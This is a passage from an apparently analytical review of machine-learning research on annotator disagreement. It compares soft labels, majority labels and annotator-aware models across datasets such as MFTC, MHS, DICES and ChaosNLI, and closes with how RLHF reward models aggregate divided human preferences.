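| Ordinary, uncertain items | 46.2 | 0.110 | 38.4 | 0.427 | 0.1% |
| Full data | 59.0 | 0.105 | 37.1 | 0.479 | – |
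| **MFTC, care** | | | | | |
| Annotator-centric | 76.6–80.7 | 0.037–0.040 | 58.6–61.6 | 0.243–0.258 | 0.4–5.6% |
| Ordinary, random items | 79.0 | 0.037 | 58.6 | 0.255 | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, uncertain items | 79.4 | 0.037 | 58.3 | 0.253 | 12.7% |
| Full data | 81.1 | 0.032 | 51.2 | 0.251 | – |
| **MHS, dehumanise** | | | | | |
| Annotator-centric | 30.5–33.6 | 0.079–0.081 | 31.3–32.8 | 0.478–0.513 | 3–62.5% |
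| Ordinary, random items | 32.8 | 0.077 | 33.9 | 0.496 | 60.1% |
| Ordinary, uncertain items | 33.3 | 0.080 | 33.1 | 0.497 | 24.7% |
| Full data | 28.0 | 0.075 | 20.2 | 0.547 | – |

### The evidence for the claim about polarised agreement

On the care task of MFTC, the dataset that van der Meer and colleagues call polarised, a model trained on the full data predicts both the majority label and the label distribution better than a model trained with any version of their method.

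The learning curve they present for the claim comes instead from MHS, which they describe as having mostly medium entropy. The curve's caption refers to "high disagreement", which isn't the same as bimodal agreement.

The MHS result wouldn't establish the claim even if the dataset were polarised. The annotator-centric method scores 30.5 to 33.6 on F1, against 28.0 for full-data training, but ordinary active learning, which also learns from aggregated labels, reaches 32.8 and 33.3. Choosing annotators cleverly doesn't help either, since picking both items and annotators at random gives 33.6, the joint best score. Full-data training still has the lowest divergence from the label distribution.

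In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, van der Meer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that polarised agreement left both kinds of active learning with little or no improvement over full-data training. The per-annotator scores and label savings for the three main tasks are the same in both versions, so only their interpretation changed. The earlier interpretation fits MFTC better, at least for F1, divergence and the number of labels saved. Van der Meer's doctoral thesis, *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (2025), repeats the published claim unchanged.

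### The same labels with different training settings

The best support for the method on MFTC is the mean per-annotator F1, which rises from 51.2 with full-data training to as much as 61.6. Someone who cares about individual annotators' views might accept slightly lower accuracy on the majority label for this gain.

However, the variant that scored 61.6 had used 99.6% of the available labels, so it can't have succeeded by picking better ones. Ordinary active learning with random items had used 99.8% of the labels, as soft labels, and scored 58.6. About 7 of the 10 points therefore separate two models trained on practically the same soft labels.

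The training settings are the most likely explanation. Van der Meer and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for full-data training and 0.00001 for both kinds of active learning. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model. They had tuned the full-data rate by raising it in steps until the model tended to overfit within a single pass through the data. The schedules also differed. Full-data training ran for at most 50 passes and stopped early if it wasn't improving. The annotator-centric runs made 20 or 30 passes in each of 20 to 50 rounds, after which van der Meer and colleagues kept the model from the best round. Repeating full-data training at the lower rate would be the obvious check.

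The MHS results are a further reason to suspect the settings. Ordinary active learning with random items just trains on a growing random sample of comments with all their labels. On the dehumanise task, its best model was trained on about 40% of the labels, yet it beat the model trained on all of them by almost 5 points on F1 and almost 14 on mean per-annotator F1. A random 40% of the data shouldn't produce a better model than the full dataset if the training is otherwise the same.

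The per-annotator gap on MFTC is also odd. The majority label for a tweet is the one that the most annotators chose, so a model that predicts it better should usually agree with more individuals. Averaging over people can weaken this link, because someone with five test labels counts as much as someone with five hundred. Even so, a ten-point gap in the other direction is surprising, and the scoring code is worth checking along with the training settings.

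### Tasks with more and less disagreement

Van der Meer and colleagues originally expected the most subjective tasks to benefit most, especially on the worst-off scores. They tested this by comparing three tasks within MFTC and three within MHS, using random items and semantic diversity.

On loyalty, the MFTC task with the most disagreement, full-data training gave the best results for the worst-off annotators, with a divergence of 0.309 compared with 0.370 for the annotator-centric method. The annotator-centric method had the higher mean per-annotator F1 (57.3 against 51.2). On the dehumanise task, where agreement was low, its mean per-annotator F1 was lower than that of ordinary active learning (31.3 against 33.9). On the genocide task, where people agree more, it appeared to score much higher (70.0 against 33.9).

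The genocide result is probably a copying error, because 33.9 is also the score that ordinary active learning got on the dehumanise task. In the first version's tables, ordinary active learning has the same per-annotator scores and label savings on the dehumanise, genocide and respect tasks, to the last printed digit and for both ways of choosing items. Three tasks with such different levels of agreement are unlikely to produce identical results by chance. The published appendix still has the repeated figures for the respect task, and one of the annotator-centric rows there has the same F1 and divergence as a dehumanise row for ordinary active learning.

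Full-data training also scored 70.0 on the genocide task, so without the suspect figures the method has no visible advantage there. The remaining results, for loyalty and dehumanise, are mixed and don't clearly show that the method helps more as disagreement grows. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that more varied opinions require more annotators per item. This is plausible, but it can't be tested on MFTC and MHS because almost all their items have so few labels.

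### What the per-annotator scores reward

The choice of metric matters a great deal in these results, and per-annotator scores can penalise a model that matches the label distribution perfectly. Suppose every comment splits 6–4 and the same four people always dissent. A model that predicts 0.6 for the majority label matches the distribution exactly, but its divergence is 0.237 from each majority annotator's label and 0.396 from each dissenter's. A model that predicts 0.5 for everything has a divergence of 0.311 from every annotator's label.

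The second model describes the population less accurately, and its average score over the ten people is slightly worse (0.311 against 0.300). But its worst-off score is better (0.311 against 0.396). A model can therefore look fairer to minorities by exaggerating how many people agree with them.

Something like this seems to have happened with representation diversity on DICES. Its worst-off divergence was by far the best, at 0.370 compared with 0.447 to 0.453 for the other strategies, but its divergence from the label distribution was the worst, at 0.142 compared with 0.098 to 0.103. Late in training, only 17% of conversations had an entropy in the correct band based on the labels it had collected, compared with 57% to 64% for the other strategies, and the entropy tended to be too high. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that seeking an even mix of labels can make a method too sensitive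 to noise and very small minorities. This might be acceptable in a moderation tool that should flag anything a minority might object to, but it would be a serious fault in an estimate of how many people object.

The mean per-annotator divergence can err in the other direction, by favouring an overconfident model. If annotators split 80/20, a model that predicts the true share of 0.8 has an average divergence of 0.208 from the individual labels, while a model that predicts 0.95 gets a better score of 0.191. Neither score can replace a comparison with the full label distribution.

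The worst-off scores also depend on very few people or very few labels. MFTC has 23 annotators, so the worst-off tenth is about two people. MHS has 7,807 annotators but only around 5,800 labels in its test set, so many of the people who appear there have a single label, which the model gets either right or wrong. The worst-off F1 is zero if a tenth of the annotators have no correct prediction, and it is zero for every method on all three MHS tasks. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to high disagreement, but that doesn't explain why it also happens on the genocide task.

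A much broader study suggests that dissenters are hard to predict whatever the method. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including MHS. Several of these algorithms learn from each annotator's past labels, which TinyBERT can't do in van der Meer and colleagues' set-up. Prediction errors tended to be larger for annotators whose labels more often differed from other people's labels for the same text. Errors were not significantly larger for annotators with fewer labels, but each algorithm ran only once per dataset and the study could have missed a real effect. If this holds generally, collecting more labels from a dissenter won't necessarily make that person easier to predict.

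### How far the size of the pool matters

The method's strongest results were on DICES. The best variant combines uncertainty sampling with semantic diversity. It scored 63.1 on F1 with 38% fewer labels, compared with 59.0 for full-data training, and also did better on every other metric in the study.

The four-point F1 gain is weak evidence of an improvement, because the test set had about 99 conversations and nearly identical training data can produce larger differences. Each round requested one label for every one of the 792 training conversations, so choosing items at random or by uncertainty made no difference to which items were labelled. The two versions have identical scores for three of the four annotator strategies, but for semantic diversity they score 61.0 and 63.1, presumably because of chance or the order in which the method handled the items. The gap is larger for ordinary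 active learning, whose two versions scored 59.1 and 46.2 although both ended up with 99.9% of the labels.

The experiment's design guaranteed part of the saving in labels. The annotator-centric runs had an initial round of random labels and then 50 more rounds. Together these used about 40,400 of the roughly 57,700 labels in the training set, or 70%, so every variant was certain to save at least 30%. The reported savings are also measured at the best round, which van der Meer and colleagues identified after the run had finished, using a separately labelled validation set. A real project would have to decide when to stop without seeing the later rounds.

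Still, using fewer labels did little harm. Choosing annotators at random used 37% fewer labels and gave a divergence of 0.100 and a mean per-annotator F1 of 43.2, almost the same as the best variant's 0.098 and 43.9. On these scores, choosing annotators carefully therefore added little to the benefit of asking fewer people. That isn't surprising, because 46 labels describe a conversation nearly as well as 73. By the approximate formula for three options, the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low by 0.03 bits on average with 46 labels, compared with 0.02 bits with 73.

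Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their method needs a large and diverse pool of annotators. A large pool does look necessary, because with three or four people per item the method has almost no choice of annotators. But the study doesn't show that a large pool is sufficient. DICES is the only dataset that has one, and it also has different content, a different label scale and far fewer items than the others. Repeating the DICES experiment with only four randomly chosen annotators per conversation would show how much pool size matters by itself.

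### Later work on choosing annotators

Later studies have taken up the idea of choosing annotators, but they test different methods or ask different questions, so they aren't replications.

The closest comparison is Wang and Plank's slightly older *ACTOR* (2023), which also combined active learning with labels from several people but used a model with a separate output for each annotator. They report performance comparable to training on all the labels while saving 70% of the annotation budget. This is better evidence for annotator-aware models than the study by van der Meer and colleagues, whose model never predicts a particular person's label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* criticises both methods for treating all variation between labels as genuine. This matters because a strategy that seeks out unusual annotators will also tend to find careless ones.

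When a task has correct answers, it is usually best to choose accurate annotators. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) tested several methods on news articles with a pool of ten annotators. Restricting the pool to the three most accurate clearly helped CEAL, which tries to find the single best annotator for each text. It slightly harmed ActiveLab, which selects annotators and also divides the budget between new texts and repeat labels. But nobody can rank annotators by accuracy if they legitimately disagree. For such tasks, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes spending a limited human budget on people who cover the range of viewpoints, and using a language model's labels alongside theirs.

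Developers who train language models on human preferences must also choose which comparison to show and whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that make both choices together. Many methods for choosing annotators give each person a "rationality" score and favour those whose expertise should be most useful. If such a method assumes that everyone has the same preferences, a person who sincerely holds a minority view can look irrational. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) instead examines how to divide a shared feedback budget among different kinds of people.

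## How the gain from keeping labels changes with disagreement in other experiments

Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, found early evidence that keeping all the labels doesn't always help more when annotators disagree more, so a dataset's level of agreement isn't enough to choose a training target. They trained models on soft labels from five datasets, with and without a form of temperature scaling. With this scaling, the model multiplies its raw scores for each item by a number it learns to predict from the item. A low number flattens the prediction, so doubtful items have less influence on training.

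| Dataset | Main cause of disagreement | Agreement | Labels per item | Accuracy without scaling | Accuracy with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe, outdoor photos | Overlapping categories | 0.73 | 2.5 | 84.97 | 86.29 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | Ambiguous words | 0.73 | 5 or more | 79.96 | 80.01 |
| Phrase Detectives, whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned | Ambiguity and carelessness | 0.77 | 11.9 | 92.95 | 93.00 |
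| ArMIS, misogyny in Arabic tweets | Political outlook | 0.77 | 3 | 77.79 | 76.83 |
| CIFAR-10H, small photos | Blurry images | 0.92 | 51 | 66.58 | 63.89 |

LabelMe and the parts-of-speech data have the same level of annotator agreement, but scaling significantly improved accuracy only on LabelMe, where several categories can fit one photo and annotators choose among them more or less arbitrarily. Phrase Detectives and ArMIS also have the same level of agreement, but scaling significantly improved the match with the annotators' label distribution on Phrase Detectives and significantly worsened it on ArMIS.

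Uma and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on why annotators disagree. But they had few datasets for each cause, and the number of labels per item ranged from 2.5 to 51, so other differences between the datasets could explain the pattern. All their models learned from soft labels, so the results don't show when soft labels beat majority labels.

### One hundred labels for every item

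Guneet Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* comes closer to a clean test, because every item has the same number of labels (100). Kohli took DeBERTa, a small language model already trained for natural language inference on other data, trained it further on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, and tested it on 467 others.

The comparison includes label smoothing, which needs no extra annotation and treats every item as equally uncertain. It takes a fixed share of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the options. With 30% smoothing and three options, the majority label always gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each. If soft labels helped only by making the model less confident, smoothing should work equally well.

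Besides accuracy on the majority label, Kohli measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' label distribution and the model's. A third score, entropy correlation, compares the entropy of the model's prediction with the entropy of the annotators' labels across items. It is high when the model is most uncertain about the items that people most disagree about. These are averages over five runs:

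| Training target | Accuracy | Divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| 5% smoothing | 0.765 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| 30% smoothing | 0.774 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| 50% smoothing | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft label | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The difference in accuracy, 0.778 versus 0.769, amounts to about four test items and isn't statistically significant, so judged by accuracy alone, the other labels would seem nearly worthless. Smoothing brings the model closer to the annotators' distribution but doesn't improve entropy correlation, because it contains no information about which items people dispute.

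Majority labels score better than soft labels on the usual measure of calibration, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.098. The measure takes the majority label as correct, so a model that gives a label a probability of 62% when 62% of people chose it counts as underconfident.

Kohli also divided the test items into thirds by the entropy of their labels. The figures are divergences:

| Training target | Low entropy | Medium entropy | High entropy |
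|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| 30% smoothing | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 50% smoothing | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

The advantage of soft labels over majority labels grows from 0.037 to 0.101 to 0.132. This is the best evidence that keeping labels helps more where people disagree more, and differences in the number of labels can't explain the increase. The increase also fits the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which a majority vote discards the most information about borderline items.

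Some of the advantage on contested items comes just from lower confidence, though. With 50% smoothing, the model did better than with soft labels on the high-entropy third, but its divergence on the low-entropy third was more than twice as high. Unlike smoothing, real labels let the model have low confidence on some items and high confidence on others.

Two further checks support the main result. When Kohli built the soft labels from 80 annotators and scored the models against the other 20, the entropy correlation was 0.577 with soft labels and 0.425 with majority labels. With RoBERTa, another language model, the correlations were 0.615 and 0.353. Soft labels also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 0.747 to 0.784, so they may improve accuracy in models that start out weaker than DeBERTa, where the change was negligible.

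### Ten labels to match a distribution, more to rank items

Kohli drew smaller random samples from each training item's 100 labels to find out how many labels the soft targets need. Each percentage is the share of the improvement from majority labels to 100-label soft labels that a sample achieved.

| Labels per training item | Divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
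|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About ten labels per item are enough to match the label distribution, but ranking items by disagreement takes 20 to 50. Divergence depends mainly on the majority label's share, which a few people can estimate fairly well, whereas entropy also depends on how the remaining labels are split. The entropy of three labels correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten labels and 0.85 for twenty.

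A model trained on three labels per item therefore predicted disagreement about new items better (0.569) than three actual labels for those items did (0.44). The model can do this because it combines evidence from thousands of similar items. This is a reason to train a model to find contested items, even when each item has few labels.

Adding a third of an imaginary label to each option improved the results for small samples. With ten labels, it lowered the divergence to 0.137, practically the same as with 100 labels. Adding a whole imaginary label to each option made the results worse when there were only three real labels.

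These numbers are probably a little optimistic for a real project. Kohli reduced only the training labels, and used all 100 labels on each of 467 validation items to choose which version of the model to keep. So the "three-label" models used about 6,500 labels for training and 46,700 for validation. Kohli also kept the number of items the same, so the results don't show whether it is better to collect 20,000 labels on 2,000 items or on 10,000.

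A smaller experiment on DICES, the chatbot safety data, produced a similar pattern. Three labels gave 90% of the improvement in divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Kohli also ran Dawid and Skene's method on both sets of DICES conversations. The method assumes each conversation has one true answer, and it assigned one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in the larger set and 98% in the smaller one.

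### Ordinary and ambiguous digits

Collecting more labels can change an item's majority label as well as reveal disagreement. Accuracy may then improve just because some wrong labels have been replaced. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these effects using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a set of machine-generated blends of two digits, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9.

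An average of six people judged each image. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, so the soft labels include each person's doubt as well as disagreement between people. Annotators were unanimous on 60% of the ordinary images, and their majority label differed from the original label on about 3%. For the ambiguous images, the figures were 19% and about 33%.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across the three networks, in percentage points.

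| Training images | Test images | From original to new majority labels | From new majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Ordinary | Disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous | Unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous | Disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Soft labels add 4.0 to 7.1 points on the ambiguous set, beyond the effect of correcting the majority label. But the gain is about as large on images that everyone agreed on as on disputed ones. Training on a blend of 4 and 9 may also help the network recognise a clear 4. If so, disagreement in the training data matters more for accuracy than disagreement about the image being classified.

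The gain on unanimous images is uncertain because the printed percentages imply a test set of only about 80 such images, so a difference of four points would be about three images. Besides differing in ambiguity, the two collections have different origins, since people wrote one and a neural network generated the other.

On disputed images, soft labels reduced the divergence between the networks and the annotators by 0.37 to 0.43 for the ambiguous set and by 0.50 to 0.99 for the ordinary set. Soft labels therefore improved this match less, in absolute terms, on the more ambiguous dataset, although they improved accuracy more there. Pavlovic and colleagues regard better calibration on difficult images as the main benefit of soft labels, and the results for ordinary digits support this.

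### Smaller gains on hate speech and sexism

Soft labels have done less well on tasks where each item has only a few labels and annotators disagree about social norms. In the HateXplain dataset, three annotators labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) sorted these posts by type of disagreement and found no group on which soft labels did significantly better than majority labels.

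*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared training targets for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Macro F1 didn't change significantly in any of 16 comparisons with majority-label training. Soft labels improved the match with annotators on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

That looks like a real cost, but a small number of labels would produce the same pattern even with a perfect model. Suppose every comment splits 80/20 in the population and three people label each one. One model correctly predicts 0.8 for the majority label, and an overconfident model predicts 0.95. These are their divergences, in bits, for the two most common results:

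| Labels from three annotators | Share of comments | Model that predicts 0.8 | Model that predicts 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for the majority label | 51% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 2–1 for the majority label | 38% | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The correct model seems to do worse on "unanimous" comments and to predict too much disagreement, although all the comments are equally contested. Only more labels per test item can show whether a model is wrong about the clear comments or right about the wider population. In the ChaosNLI experiment, which used 100 labels per item to determine which items were clear, soft labels also helped on the clearest third.

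### A separate output for each annotator

Soft labels can't show that the same people keep dissenting, so researchers have also built models that predict each person's labels. Davani and colleagues introduced the design that many later studies build on. A language model, BERT, converts each text into 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a head, uses them to predict that person's label. During training, a text contributes to the loss only through the heads of the people who labelled it, but every text helps to train the shared BERT model. When a single answer is needed, the model takes a vote across the heads' predictions.

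They compared this multi-task model with two alternatives. An ensemble trains a separate model for each annotator, so nothing learned from one person's labels helps predict another's. A multi-label model has one output layer that produces a yes-or-no answer for every annotator at once. The results below are for predicting the majority label in the Gab Hate Corpus, where 18 people gave an average of 4,807 labels each.

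| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model gained two points on F1 with almost no extra computation. Much of its advantage came from flagging fewer harmless comments that contained slurs or the names of social groups, but it also missed more hateful ones. A stricter threshold for the majority-label model might have had a similar effect.

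On GoEmotions, where some annotators gave fewer than 100 labels, the multi-task model outperformed the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 training labels, the multi-task model did better on four. Its average deficit over the six emotions shrank from 0.8 points to almost zero. Having more labels per person seems to have removed the multi-task model's disadvantage, but it didn't make that model clearly better.

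None of these comparisons includes a model trained on soft labels, so they can't show that annotator identity was responsible for the gain. Davani and colleagues' results suggest that identity may not be necessary for predicting disagreement. The spread of the heads' predictions matched the annotators' disagreement better than the majority-label model's confidence did. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly, without any heads, did about as well as the spread, with a correlation of 0.47.

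The HateXplain study compared all three targets. Whichever target the model learned from, about 70% of its predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label. The study describes separate heads as "more honest, not more accurate". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* notes that averaging the heads can hide minority views that individual heads have learned. It would be fairer to test such a model on whether it predicts each person's own labels.

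### Grouping annotators who agree

A head trained on one annotator's labels learns little when that annotator labelled few items, so *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators before training. Belay and colleagues calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items both labelled, and cluster those with high agreement. The number of clusters is usually three, which is the minimum number of labels per item in most of the datasets. Each cluster takes a vote on each item, and the model learns one head per cluster instead of one per annotator.

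The experiments cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. Only 15 datasets have more annotators than labels per item and so allow real clustering. On these, the average macro F1 was 52.7 for majority labels, 57.2 for a head per annotator and 64.1 for a head per cluster. An advantage of more than 11 points over majority labels would be remarkable, but several of the majority-label models seem to have failed to train:

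| Dataset | Reported macro F1 with majority labels | Macro F1 from always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin sentiment | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Mozambican Portuguese sentiment | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| English hate speech | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Yoruba sentiment | 51.9 in one table, 21.9 in another | 21.9 |

The English dataset is again the Gab Hate Corpus. The majority-label model of Davani and colleagues had an F1 of 57.3 on hateful comments there, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 76. That is higher than the best result with clusters, 73.6, although the two studies used different language models and divided the data differently.

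Clusters beat individual heads on 11 of the 15 datasets. The average gain is 6.9 points, but it falls to 1.5 without three sentiment datasets on which the individual heads scored 33 or less. For the English emotion data, *Beyond Majority Voting* takes its comparison scores from Davani and colleagues, who used a different language model. Clustering may well help when a few annotators did most of the work, but these results don't show by how much. It also discards any dissent within a cluster, and three clusters may not match the number of viewpoints.

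### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested annotator-aware models more directly, by asking teams to predict each person's labels. Leonardelli and colleagues scored the irony and inference tasks by the share of wrong answers, and the sarcasm and paraphrase tasks by the average distance from the true rating as a share of the scale. Lower scores are better. The last three columns show the three best teams overall.

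| Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator (average) | Most common label | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, six points | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase, 11 points | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference, three labels | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

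Opt-ICL trained a large language model on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators disagreed, then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, it put as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. Including these labels greatly improved the results, while details such as age and gender made almost no difference. The twinhter team trained a much smaller model, based on BERT, on pairs of a text and an annotator.

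For their submission, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without further training. They showed it ten of a person's earlier labels and asked it to label a new item as that person would. Its predictions reproduced habits such as one annotator's frequent use of 0 on the paraphrase scale. The model also tended to predict unanimous labels for items that looked simple but that people disagreed on. Two other language models did worse on irony than always choosing the most common label. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to poor support for some of the nine languages.

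The largest improvements were on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything and explained their labels in writing. All three teams used these explanations, which most datasets lack. On irony, only the winner did significantly better than always giving the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task harder, but the sarcasm data have more annotators and far fewer labels from each, and the best error there was a third lower than the baseline. Sarcasm was rated on a six-point scale, which may reveal more about a person's habits than the yes-or-no question used for irony.

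All three top teams built their soft labels by adding up their predictions for individual annotators. However, two teams that used no information about annotators also tied for first place on some tasks. PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL on the irony distributions, with a distance of 0.428 compared with 0.422, and Uncertain Mis(Takes) tied for first on inference.

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition shows that models can learn the habits of annotators they were trained on. It did not test whether they can predict the judgements of new annotators.

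### Too few labels from each person

Annotator-aware training can fail when each person has labelled few items. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained DisCo, a model that takes a text and an annotator's identity as input, on three datasets. The average annotator had given 17 labels in Measuring Hate Speech, and 64 and 479 in the other two datasets, which cover offensive posts.

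A model that has learned different viewpoints should sometimes predict different labels for the same text when only the annotator changes. Anand and colleagues tested this on texts that people had labelled differently. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, for more than 75% of these texts, DisCo gave only one label a probability above 0.5, whoever the annotator was. For about 12%, more than one label passed 0.5, depending on the annotator. These texts were in DisCo's training data, so it failed to learn most of these disagreements even though it had seen the annotators' answers.

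Anand and colleagues blame the small number of labels per annotator. This is plausible, but Measuring Hate Speech also has the fewest labels per text (2.3) and offers three options, while the other datasets offer two. A better test would take the dataset with 479 labels per annotator and reduce it to 17 per annotator.

Oddly, this is also the dataset on which DisCo's F1 looks best, at 0.75 compared with 0.68 for a model trained on aggregated labels. The comparison means little, because DisCo predicted each person's label, while the other model predicted a category based on a statistical score that combined everyone's ratings.

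No study establishes a minimum number of labels per person. On the competition's sarcasm data, which has about 37 labels per annotator, a team that built on DisCo did worse than predicting the most common label. The three best teams did better than that with the same labels, so the design of the model evidently matters too.

### Disagreement and the number of labels change together

The clearest gains from soft labels come from datasets with many labels per item, and several of the disappointing results come from datasets with few. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item and HateXplain has three, but they also differ in subject and in why people disagree. The annotator-centric active learning study has the same problem, because its datasets range from about three to 73 labels per item.

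Having few labels makes the training targets less accurate, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, since training with three labels per item gave most of the improvement in divergence on ChaosNLI. But Kohli could always score those models against 100 labels per item. With only three labels per test item, many contested items look unanimous and a real improvement is harder to detect. Repeating the comparison by thirds with 3, 10 and 50 labels, for both training and testing, would separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the number of labels.

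The experiments also mostly sort items by the amount of disagreement, without distinguishing two camps from scattered opinions, as Pavlopoulos and Likas did when they put polarised posts in a separate class. With these limits, the evidence favours different targets for different purposes:

| Purpose and data | Target the evidence favours | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the majority label, with a strong model or mostly clear items | Majority label is usually enough | No significant gain in accuracy for DeBERTa on ChaosNLI, or in macro F1 in *What Majority Labels Hide* | RoBERTa and the small digit networks gained accuracy from soft labels |
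| Predict how a population divides | Soft label, ideally from about ten people per item | Lower divergence at every level of disagreement in Kohli's study | Gains are less clear on hate speech and sexism |
| Find the items people dispute most | Soft label, from 20 to 50 people per item | Entropy correlation of 0.643, compared with 0.487 for majority labels | The numbers come mainly from one task |
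| Predict known people who have each labelled many items | Annotator-aware | Large gains on the two competition datasets with four annotators | Explanations also helped there, and gains on irony were small |
| Learn from people who have each labelled fewer than about 20 items | Soft label, as the safer choice | DisCo rarely learned different answers for different people in the study by Anand and colleagues | One dataset, and no direct comparison with soft labels |
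| Predict people with no earlier labels | No clear winner | Demographic details barely helped in the tests by Orlikowski and colleagues | The competition didn't test new annotators |

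## Divided preferences in the training of language models

A classifier can estimate that 60% of people find a comment offensive, but a chatbot usually has to give one response. Developers decide which responses to encourage partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, so each item is a pair of responses and its label is an annotator's choice. A reward model learns from these choices to give any response a score, called its reward, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

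### How choices become rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training a reward model minimises cross-entropy, so if a share p of annotators prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap between the rewards for A and B is ln(p/(1 − p)). A 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.197, and a 60/40 split gives 0.405.

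When annotators split 50/50 between two answers, the reward gap is zero, whether half firmly want a blunt answer and half a gentle one, or all of them find the two equally good and choose at random. A gap of 0.405 is just as ambiguous, because it could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from a slight preference that everyone shares.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs that one comparison from each person can't distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong preferences. Two comparisons from each person can, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured. Identifying the two camps that disagreed about insults and swearing also took more than one label per person.

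### Two camps and a compromise

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and 55% of people rank A first, C second and B last, while the other 45% rank B first, C second and A last. Everyone always chooses the response they rank higher.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every response independently.

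| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.134 |
| C | 45% | 55% | – | 50% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 45% | 45% | −0.134 |

A comes first by a small margin, but RLHF can make the chatbot choose it almost every time. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the response's reward and k controls how strongly training favours high rewards. If the three responses start out equally likely, the chatbot gives A 38% of the time when k is 1, 75% when k is 10 and 99.9% when k is 50. With no penalty, everyone gets A, including the 45% who like it least, although C is nobody's last choice.

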